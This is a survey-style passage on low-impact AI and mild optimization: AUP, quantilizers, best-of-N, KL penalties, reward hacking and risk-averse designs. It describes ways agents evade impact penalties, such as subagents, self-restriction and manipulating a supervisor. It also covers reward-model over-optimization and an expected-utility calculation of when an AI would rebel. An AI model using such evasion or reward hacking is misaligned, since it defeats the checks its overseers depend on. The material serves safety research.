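Now suppose there are parts for a second robot nearby. The agent assembles a helper in the next square without changing its own distance from the teleporter. Its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter itself, so its attainable utility remains 0.729 and it incurs no penalty. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then pursue the blue button by any means. Because of the wait, switching the helper on doesn't change how quickly the agent can reach the red button. From then on the agent does nothing, which is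 also the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is always zero. The helper walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. According to Armstrong, the plan benefits the agent whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

Inaction rollouts restrict the helper only slightly. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the helper a different rule. It must keep the agent's abilities as they were while the agent stays idle, and otherwise it may do anything. A powerful helper could follow this rule by assisting or obstructing the agent as needed.

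The ordinary inaction baseline works somewhat better, because the penalty doesn't vanish when the agent stops moving. In another of Armstrong's grids, the agent starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty for getting any closer, so it has to take a 28-move detour to the blue button. A helper can go straight there in nine moves. The measure still has some effect, because the helper can't press the red button on the way without causing a penalty, but it now penalizes only pressing the button, when it was supposed to penalize having the power to press it.

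Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the agent can build a mobile helper only by giving up its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and its attainable utility falls from γ¹⁵ to 0. Armstrong concluded that a subagent mostly neutralizes AUP but not relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and neutralizes both with the stepwise baseline. Researchers had adopted the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting, but it made the subagent problem worse. Naiff and Goel are less confident about relative reachability even with the inaction baseline, because an agent that gains enough power can change the world drastically and still keep its own options open.

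The agent can also use this trick without a helper. Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty based on what the agent could do later gives it a reason to restrict itself. For example, an agent that could stop itself from turning while it walks could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a human to do the work.

One repair is to count the helper's abilities as well as the agent's, but the formula would then need a way to distinguish helpers from other objects. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a helper with a fixed program is not clearly different. A reader considered simplifying the AUP formula to close the loophole, but thought the agent might then stop people from getting too good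 at the auxiliary goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents.

Turner's repair penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own task. A helper that kept this ability low would seem to defeat its own purpose. Armstrong got around this too, by timing when the helper starts work. The agent programs the helper so that, if it is finished on schedule, it restrains the agent for one turn and then starts on the task. If it is finished a turn late, it starts at once. Work on the task begins at the same moment either way, so at each step continuing to build gives the agent no measurable gain over pausing, and the penalty is zero.

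Turner broadly agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP. In a comment on Armstrong's first post, he called keeping measured power in line with real power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He also observed that people had often declared AUP doomed because of problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. That is a fair reason for patience, but several redesigns did not fix this problem, and the powerful agents that the penalty was meant to restrain are the most able to exploit it.

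### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any impact measure could avoid depending on human values and prevent every catastrophe while still leaving the AI able to do useful things. He made the argument in discussions of Turner's 2018 posts and returned to it in March 2019. He did not claim to have proved it, but he wanted anyone proposing a new measure to explain why it was an exception.

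Any two of the conditions are easy to meet. For example, suppose a task is worth at most 1 and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. The agent will never act, so the penalty is safe, and it involves no human values. Shah pointed out that this penalty meets nearly all of Turner's sixteen requirements.

Shah also imagined a world in which people cared enormously about being better than machines at games. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe there. A measure that doesn't depend on human values assigns AlphaGo the same impact in that world as in ours, so it must either allow AlphaGo in both or forbid it in both.

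Turner replied that people can recover from losing at Go, and that an impact measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the agent does. He thought that a single defeat would not permanently ruin human goals. A reader suggested a possible exception, the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner agreed that AUP does nothing to prevent suffering within an agent's own computations, but he considered this a separate problem.

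Turner also warned against concluding too quickly that something is impossible. He had worked on AUP alone for about two months, and similar pessimism had already held the subject back. He thought AUP might take some account of values indirectly, because an agent that expects people to switch it off for doing things they disapprove of will tend to avoid those things. Shah liked this effect but replied that, if AUP relied largely on it, AUP would be a way of learning values, not an impact measure. Turner answered that the effect doesn't require anyone to teach the agent values.

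Much of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. If a catastrophe is any outcome that people would find terrible, Shah's argument is very hard to rebut. If it is only a permanent loss of control over the future, limiting the agent's power might be enough, and power may be definable without reference to values. Turner's position depends on the narrower definition. It also requires a measure of power that agents can't evade, and Armstrong's subagents are a reason to doubt that one exists.

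Krakovna came to agree with Shah, saying on AXRP in 2021 that it was probably impossible to construct an impact measure that was both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want. Filan had asked her about a version of Arbital's hurricane problem. In another version, from Filan's test cases, an AI cools a data centre by directing hurricanes at industrial countries, which then emit less greenhouse gas. The total number of hurricanes stays the same, so a measure based only on that number would not penalize the AI.

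Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions each produce output worth 100 points. One releases 10 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, and the other releases 20 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne, the toxic reaction earns 100 − 10λ and the harmless one earns 100 − 20λ. The agent prefers the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant when λ is above 10. A designer could weight the two kinds of waste differently, but that requires deciding which effects are bad, and the designer may make the same mistakes as in the original reward. The penalty also discourages unexpected benefits. If the plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, Lindner and colleagues would want the agent to use it.

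Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on what people care about, and propose that the agent learn it from them. They expect this to be easier than learning people's values, because even people with opposed values, such as Gandhi and Hitler, would have agreed that invading Poland was a big event. Where people disagree, the agent can treat an action as impactful if anyone considers it so. Overestimating impact would only make the agent somewhat less useful. Rough proxies may also work. For example, the moon's disappearance would be a sure sign of high impact even to someone who didn't care about the moon.

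This seems a sensible retreat, but it gives up the hope that low impact has a simple core that designers can state without reference to values. It also leaves two of the early worries about low impact unresolved. The measure may stop working as the agent learns more about the world, and the agent may tamper with the model it uses to judge impact. Naiff and Goel found little research on these two problems.

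### Preserving future tasks

The argument about values raises a more basic question. Why should an agent avoid a change that nobody has called bad? Krakovna and colleagues' answer, mentioned earlier, was that the change might rule out something people want done later. Their 2020 method treats the current task as the first of two. Since nobody knows what the next one will be, the agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do many possible tasks:

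bonus(s) = λ (1 − γ) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s), where V_i(s) = E[ γ^N_i(s) ]

In each future task i, the agent must reach a goal state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal from state s. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. The weight λ, which they write as β, multiplies a bonus here instead of a penalty. If γ is the chance that the current task continues for another step, then 1 − γ is the chance that it ends now and the next one begins. When the current task ends, this factor is 1 instead of 1 − γ.

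By itself, the bonus encourages interference. In a simplified sushi restaurant, for example, there are two states: the dish is either uneaten or eaten. By default, a human eats it on the first step, but the agent can prevent this. Once the dish is gone, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it. With γ = 0.9 and the two states equally likely as goals, the agent's total bonus after the first step is 0.45λ if it lets the human eat and 0.855λ if it keeps the food away. It would interfere even if tasks with the uneaten dish were only slightly more than a tenth as likely as tasks with the eaten one.

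To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent, which starts each future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the slower one determines the value:

V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]

The imaginary agent can never reach the state with the uneaten dish, so the real agent gets no reward for preserving it. Keeping the food away now earns 0.405λ, less than the 0.45λ for leaving the human alone.

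The same reasoning proves that the method creates no interference incentive in deterministic environments. The larger of the two step counts is at least N_i(s′), so no policy earns more than γ^N_i(s′) for any task at any moment, and an agent that follows the baseline earns exactly that much.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds. Besides the sushi, vase and box tests, they used two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places from which they can't be moved. Each exact version computes its bonus directly, while each approximate version estimates its bonus with a small neural network. The table shows the average number of bad behaviours per episode.

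| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

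The baseline removes the interference without causing more side effects. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails in the coin puzzles, as it does in the box test, because collecting a coin is also irreversible. The approximate version is much less reliable, and it still ruined about one box in three in the largest puzzle. The experiments did not include AUP. They also give little evidence about larger environments, because the exact method ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes.

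Earlier formulas rewarded preserving options because that seemed to work, while this one follows from an assumption about what people will want. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If every state is an equally likely goal, having flowers in the vase matters no more than having a chair slightly further to the left. As with relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning better weights from human feedback, which would make the measure depend on values. *Be Considerate* (2021) also describes the bonus as concerning the agent's "own ability to complete possible future tasks". A strong robot could therefore leave a piano across a doorway and lose very little, because it could always move the piano again.

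### The manipulated supervisor and the fickle voter

Filan wrote his test cases to stay focused on what people want an AI to do, because he was tempted to look for beautiful principles instead. The published methods generally did well on the familiar tests with vases, boxes and sushi. Two of the harder cases show problems that a better baseline would not obviously solve.

In one of Filan's test cases, an AI receives a new task from its supervisor every day. One evening it realizes that tomorrow's task will probably be to start an ice age. It could wait for that task or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Manipulation leads to much less impact, and Filan believed that every published method would choose it by default. A reader suggested in the comments that a stepwise baseline might avoid this. Filan first disagreed and then withdrew his argument, so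 it is uncertain whether that baseline solves the problem.

The case shows that low impact can conflict with corrigibility, which means letting people correct and direct the system. We want the AI to leave the decision to a trustworthy supervisor, even when the supervisor wants something drastic. Filan thought preventing manipulation would require limiting what the AI can predict or do, or making it defer to people deliberately. An impact measure isn't designed to do any of these.

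The other case is Armstrong and Levinstein's, in which an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who will decide an election. Apricots would lead to one winner and biscuits to another, and the voter prefers biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the AI to serve biscuits, because that is an ordinary thing for a cook to do. Filan wasn't sure, since an AI allowed to tip many close calls could have a great deal of influence. In a variant where only this AI can make the breakfast that changes the result, he leaned towards the normal breakfast, which made him more inclined to choose apricots in the original case. The difficulty lies in the informal idea of low impact, since careful people disagree about the right answer, and any formula can match only one of their answers.

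### Turner's doubts

By 2021 Turner no longer expected impact measures to make very powerful AI safe. In the discussion of his September interview with AXRP, he said they might help in small deployments, where an agent's mistakes would not matter much for most goals. For example, a warehouse robot might end up in the wrong part of the building instead of smashing furniture. He was not optimistic about using impact measures for AI that transforms the world, and he doubted that giving systems explicit low-impact objectives would be how designers made them low-impact. He still thought his concept of impact was sound. In his view, an AI that preserved people's ability to get what they want would not have harmed them, even if they later built a dangerous system themselves.

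He gave one of his reasons in notes he later added to his AUP posts. In those posts he had treated a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which he now called a serious misconception. In training, reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. An agent trained with an impact penalty might learn to avoid vases, or to behave well under test conditions, without acquiring a general aim of low impact. The theorems about AUP describe an agent that maximizes the formula, and training may not produce such an agent.

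This objection applies to almost any safety method that works by writing a better objective. It doesn't show that the definition of impact is wrong, and the SafeLife agents did cause fewer side effects when trained with the penalty. But those agents had only one kind of side effect to avoid, in environments similar to the ones they trained in, so we can't infer from the results what a far more capable system would learn.

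Turner had earlier listed other reasons for pessimism that he agreed with or found reasonable. Developers under competitive pressure may skip a penalty that makes their systems slower or less useful, and the first to set it too low could cause the disaster that everyone else had avoided. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the most likely failure was a gradual loss of control as AI makes the world change faster and faster. People would then need AI to help them manage large changes, and it is unclear what low impact would mean in that situation.

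### Four remaining uses

In 2019 Matthew Barnett, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, suggested that critics and supporters of impact measures often had different purposes in mind. He described four ways the measures might help, but did not claim that the research was especially promising.

An impact penalty could act as a regularizer, a term that machine learning researchers add in training to stop a model from drawing extreme conclusions from limited evidence. An AI that is still learning what people want would start with simple tasks such as laundry and dishes. The penalty would shrink as the AI gathered more evidence, and eventually the AI might run a company. This use does not require the measure to prevent every catastrophe, so Shah's argument is a weaker objection to it. Researchers have moved towards this terminology. Filan and Lindner both write of impact regularization, and in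 December 2022 Krakovna changed "impact measures" to "impact regularizers" in the Alignment Forum entry by Krakovna, Turner and Bloom (2020).

Barnett also proposed using a penalty only during training and testing, when a system may be unreliable and nobody yet knows what it can do. Designers would remove the penalty before deployment, so it would not make the finished product less useful. The penalty would still have to work on a system that might be trying to get around it, so Armstrong's loopholes would matter if the system were capable enough to exploit them.

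A third use is to limit the influence of AI built for a narrow purpose, such as an oracle that only answers questions. The penalty would distinguish giving a true answer from rearranging the world to give it. This use is closest to the hopes expressed on Arbital. Barnett was less optimistic about it, because an AI limited this way might be unable to compete with AIs without the penalty.

Finally, the research might help people think more clearly even if nobody ever uses a penalty. Barnett's example is the distinction between how much the world changes and how much someone's ability to achieve things changes. People had previously used "impact" for both. There is some evidence that the mathematics is useful elsewhere. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* proposes extending the AUP formula to check whether a method of optimization favours some human values over others, so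 that an AI built with it would not systematically give one group an advantage. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of AUP as one of five objectives in a strict order of priority, so the agent's safety does not depend on low impact alone. The other four are deference to people, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task.

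## Mild optimization and side effects in language models, 2022 to 2026

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D that somebody trusts and can sample from. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, supplied one by assigning a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A developer can sample as many replies as they can pay for, and a person could plausibly have written most of them. The reward model, a network trained on people's judgments to score replies, also gave developers a general-purpose proxy utility.

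Developers mostly combined the two in other ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N replies and keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to produce high-scoring replies and penalize it for moving away from D. Both methods keep an optimizer close to a trusted source, but best-of-N limits rare outputs much more strictly.

### Best-of-N sampling and the quantilizer's ceiling

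Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a reply y. Let F(y) be the chance that a random reply from D scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N replies do. If no two replies have the same score, then

P(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

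For numbers between 0 and 1 with a ≥ b, aᴺ − bᴺ is at most N(a − b). Since F(y) − F⁻(y) is D(y), P(y) is at most N × D(y). The same bound follows more simply from the fact that a reply can win only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × D(y). The expected hidden cost of best-of-N is therefore at most N times that of D, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The two methods still choose differently. The comparison below uses the earlier request for a pink car, with N = 10.

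| Action | Probability under D | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car with a brush | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Use a spray can | 0.2 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Take the car to a body shop | 0.0999 | 0.650 | 0.999 |
| Paint every car in the street | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Best-of-10 and the quantilizer both paint the whole street about ten times as often as D does, but expected proxy utility is 0.956 for best-of-10 and 0.990 for the quantilizer. Best-of-10 does worse because 35% of the time none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth of D. This agrees with Taylor's theorem that no rule with the same ceiling beats the quantilizer. In practice the loss is often worth accepting, since best-of-N doesn't require estimating where the top tenth begins.

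### Three measures of distance from D

Let w(a) be the number of times more likely an action is under the agent's policy π than under D. A quantilizer limits the largest value of w. Two other common measures limit an average, taken over the actions that the agent chooses:

χ²(π‖D) = E_π[ w ] − 1

KL(π‖D) = E_π[ log w ]

The upper one is the chi-squared divergence. The lower one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF normally uses. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

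Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-N from D is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had stated as its exact value. For N = 10, the bound is 1.40 nats, while the actual divergence in the car example is 1.28. By a similar calculation, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or 4.26 for N = 10.

If a designer allows an agent the same divergence as best-of-10 but puts no cap on w, the agent can behave almost exactly like D most of the time and use all of the allowed divergence to make one rare action more likely. The table gives the highest probability it can assign to that action.

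| Limit on the agent | Action with probability 1 in 10,000 under D | Action with probability 1 in a million under D |
|---|---|---|
| w at most 10 (best-of-10 or 0.1-quantilizer) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 4.26 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| KL divergence at most 1.40 nats | 21% | 13% |

When the action becomes a hundred times rarer under D, the limit on w makes it a hundred times rarer for the agent, the chi-squared limit makes it ten times rarer, and the KL limit makes it only slightly rarer. A KL limit therefore offers little protection against a catastrophe that D would almost never cause.

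Developers usually subtract a penalty instead of setting a fixed limit. If they subtract β times the KL divergence from the expected score, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

D(a) × e^(U(a)/β)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a chi-squared penalty, for which the best policy is

D(a) × max( (U(a) − c)/β, 0 )

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Their chi-squared divergence is half the one defined above.) An action's probability grows exponentially with its score under the KL penalty but only in a straight line under the chi-squared penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 1/9, the chi-squared penalty never makes an action more than 10 times as likely as under D. The KL penalty can make one up to e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely.

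Both ceilings disappear if scores have no upper limit. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives painting the whole street a score of 5 instead of 0.9999. With a KL penalty and β = 0.5, the agent paints the street 29% of the time, and if the faulty score is 10, it does so almost every time. Best-of-10 sampling still paints it once in 1,000 times, whatever the score, because it uses only how the options rank.

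A developer could therefore make a KL penalty much safer by replacing each score with its percentile under D, from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, no reply then becomes more than about 10 times as likely as it is under D. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found a simple way to approximate this policy. They run best-of-N with N set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, so there is always at least one reply. The KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average percentile.

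### Why choosing from more replies can make the result worse

A ceiling limits how much an agent can amplify errors in D, but the errors may already be common among the highest-scoring replies. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022 with two reward functions, one standing for what people want and the other a simpler proxy for it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarize the result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). The two functions agreed closely on typical outputs of the base model. As optimization for the proxy moved the model further from its base, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

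An invented example shows how it happens. Suppose the quality of a reply equals its percentile on the proxy, except that the top 5% are worthless replies that fool the reward model. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1)

This is 0.45 for a single reply, peaks at 0.62 for N = 4, and falls to 0.52 for N = 10 and 0.07 for N = 50. The cost bound holds throughout. For N = 10, the bound on the chance of a worthless reply is 50%, and the actual chance is 40%. For N = 50, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

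Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the proxy relates to true quality.

In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 replies to a single prompt. A softer rule chose at random among the N replies, favouring those with higher scores, and from about N = 50 it achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and again saw true reward rise and then fall. Tuning the softer rule brought true reward back to its peak. But the tuning needs a sample of true scores. If these come from a more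 expensive reward model, they will include that model's errors.

Huang and colleagues explain the decline with a bound that closely resembles Taylor's. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on replies from D. Best-of-N makes no reply more than N times as likely, so its average squared error is at most Nε², and its average error is at most

√N × ε

If ε is 0.01, this allows an error of about 0.03 for N = 10 and 0.32 for N = 1,000. They also proved that best-of-N loses about this much in some problems. Their own method, which applies the chi-squared penalty by drawing replies and rejecting some at random, has a guarantee that doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

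In these tests, a better reward model helped much more than a better selection rule, at least on questions with one correct answer. When the language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 replies per question and the smallest of four reward models scored them, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single reply, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%.

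Over-optimization persists in more recent work. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the same small reward model. They added a penalty, which they call caution, for unusual replies. A separate network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, so a large prediction error suggests that a reply is unusual. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

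| Test | Best-of-N at its peak | Best-of-512 | Reward and caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Surprisingly, choosing the most typical of 512 replies and ignoring the reward model's score (last column) beat best-of-512 on every test. It also beat the combined method on two of the three tests, although the network was trained only on replies to GSM8K questions. This is strong evidence that this reward model's highest scores were mostly errors, but it is less informative about reward models good enough to be worth following.

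The results fit Gillen's finding that the best policy sometimes excludes the top-ranked options because their estimates are too noisy. A designer could exclude them crudely by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth. The cost bound would be the same, since each action would still be at most ten times as likely as under D. But this helps only if the errors are concentrated in the top 5%, which the designer usually can't know in advance.

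### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxies whose errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. They proved that an agent can then reach any average proxy score, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from D arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the chance under D of an error larger than t is 1/t², so an error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹². An agent that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to its average proxy score. Its KL divergence from D is only about 0.00015 nats, because it still follows D 99.999% of the time. For the same reason, the true quality of its work hardly changes. Best-of-10 sampling could raise the probability of such an error only to 10⁻¹¹.

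A quantilizer avoids this trick but may still do no better on average than sampling from D. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that chooses at random, in proportion to D, among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the share of D above the threshold. They assumed that errors are independent of true quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, expected quality returns to the average under D as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always indicates a large error. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

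The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. In their search for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but as Kwa and colleagues point out, errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and later sources of reward may have heavier tails. A developer can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

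### How well the proxy must track the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason that designers choose a proxy at all, which is that it seems to track the goal in ordinary behaviour. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

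(1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

The bound gives the amount of selection a given proxy can support. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 1.54 standard deviations on average. Its χ² is 4.26, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.67. Best-of-100 raises the proxy by 2.51 standard deviations, but its χ² is about 49, so r must be above 0.93. These are worst-case figures, so weaker proxies may well work in practice.

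For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the divergence between the shares of time that two policies spend in each state and action. Kosoy's rule for quantilizing repeated decisions compares similar shares, but it penalizes the largest ratio between them, while the chi-squared divergence penalizes the average ratio. RLHF compares only the choice probabilities at each step, which can miss a gradual drift. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

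The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
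| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the unpenalized agent blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. Both penalties prevented such failures. Most of the further improvement came from comparing states as well as actions. Replacing KL with chi-squared helped less, and in RLHF the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

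### A model of people is not the people

All these methods keep an agent close to D, but a language model only predicts what people would write. Its training text includes fiction and bad advice, and the model has to guess what people would do in situations the text doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues showed that this gap matters even for an ideal predictor, one that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

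Suppose the data come from trusted people. One program predicts their behaviour well. A second makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as a particular headline, and then predicts that they will maximize the proxy. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the first one's weight. No past data can distinguish the two, so it keeps that share however much data the predictor sees. Once the event happens, the predictor assigns a probability of at least roughly one in a million to these people becoming maximizers, even if they never would.

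An agent with a KL penalty can exploit this. Maximizing from then on adds at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total KL divergence, which is very little for an agent that makes millions of decisions. More training data barely helps, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex extremely slowly. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, Cohen and colleagues found that an agent trained with a KL penalty did exploit the model's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviour. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic.

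Cohen and colleagues call quantilization a closely related approach, and it has the same weakness in a milder form. If the predictor assigns maximizing a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses its whole course of action at once would maximize at most once in 10,000 times. The bound still holds relative to the predictor, but not relative to the trusted people, whose probability of maximizing was zero. Cohen and colleagues would prefer an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but their version requires too much computation to run yet.

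### Whether anyone already has a quantilizer

On one view, a developer with a language model and a reward model can already build a quantilizer by rejection sampling. For q = 0.01, the developer draws enough replies to estimate the score that only the top 1% exceed, then keeps drawing until a reply exceeds it, which takes about 100 draws per answer. But a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AI, published in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, wrote in the comments that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

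The two views are compatible because rejection sampling puts a quantilizer around an unchanged model, while training would build the rule into the model and avoid the need for 100 draws. Developers already do something similar when they train a model to imitate the results of best-of-N, a method that Beirami and colleagues mention. But the trained network only approximates those results. An output with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear in the training examples, so they can't ensure that its probability stays within the ceiling. Two rounds of this process with N = 10 also allow a hundredfold increase in an output's probability.

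Neither approach specifies what counts as a single decision. As with repeated quantilizing, the factors of ten multiply if an agent takes the best of ten options at every step. Choosing among ten complete attempts keeps the factor at ten, but the agent must make all ten where mistakes do no harm. This is easy for an essay and often possible for code, but not when an attempt involves sending a real email. The claim that quantilizers are available now is therefore convincing for single replies but much weaker for agents that act in the world.

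### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, drops the proxy utility that a quantilizer uses to rank its options. Its simplest agent aims to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, called its aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, this agent fails if the expected total exceeds the target.

In one of the project's examples, an agent goes to a market where it can buy either three or six apples. It is certain to get there if it walks. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise comes home with nothing. It can therefore expect between 3 and 6 apples if it walks, between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport, and none if it stays at home.

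Suppose the agent's aspiration is 1 apple. It picks one action that falls short of the target and one that meets or exceeds it. For example, it might pick staying at home, with an expected total of 0, and taking transport with a plan to buy three apples, with an expected total of 2. It then chooses each half the time. If the aspiration were 3 and the agent took transport, the aspiration would be halfway between the possible expected totals of 2 and 4, so on arrival the agent would set a new one halfway between 3 and 6, at 4.5. Its expected total would still be 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The project proved that this procedure always meets a feasible target if the agent's model of the world is correct.

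Meeting a target on average is not necessarily mild. In SatisfIA's own example, an agent told to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target exactly by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But many policies usually meet the same target, so the designer can select among them by other criteria. The project suggests limiting variation in the total, randomizing more, or changing the environment less. The last criterion is low impact, so the agent would again need an impact measure to make its optimization safe.

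The design also differs greatly from current language models. SatisfIA assumes that designers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned world model, so a single large network can't serve as both. The project argues that quantilizing over complete policies soon becomes infeasible because the number of policies grows exponentially, while its own method works one step at a time. That objection is fair for sampling policies directly, but Kosoy's algorithm avoids the problem when hidden costs belong to states and add up over time.

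### Risk-averse AI

The proposal in Forethought's newsletter would keep maximization but change the utility function so that each additional unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI might prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating over a gamble on seizing control.

For example, suppose utility is the square root of resources, cooperation yields 30 units of resources, and a successful rebellion would yield 100. Cooperation then has a utility of about 5.5, and a rebellion with a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 5, so the AI cooperates. A risk-neutral AI would rebel, because rebellion yields 50 units on average. But once the chance of success exceeds about 55%, the risk-averse AI rebels too. The paper acknowledges this limit and expects the method to work for earlier systems whose rebellions might fail, not for an AI almost certain to succeed.

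One reader worried that risk aversion would remove warning signs, since AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. An author replied that paying an AI to reveal that it or others are misaligned could provide a similar warning without the damage. Another reader thought diminishing returns were also necessary to stop an AI from using the world's resources to make sure it had finished a task. Risk aversion may give an AI a reason to cooperate, but diminishing returns would not be enough to prevent this use of resources, because they allow the same endless checking as a capped score.

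### Side effects when language models act

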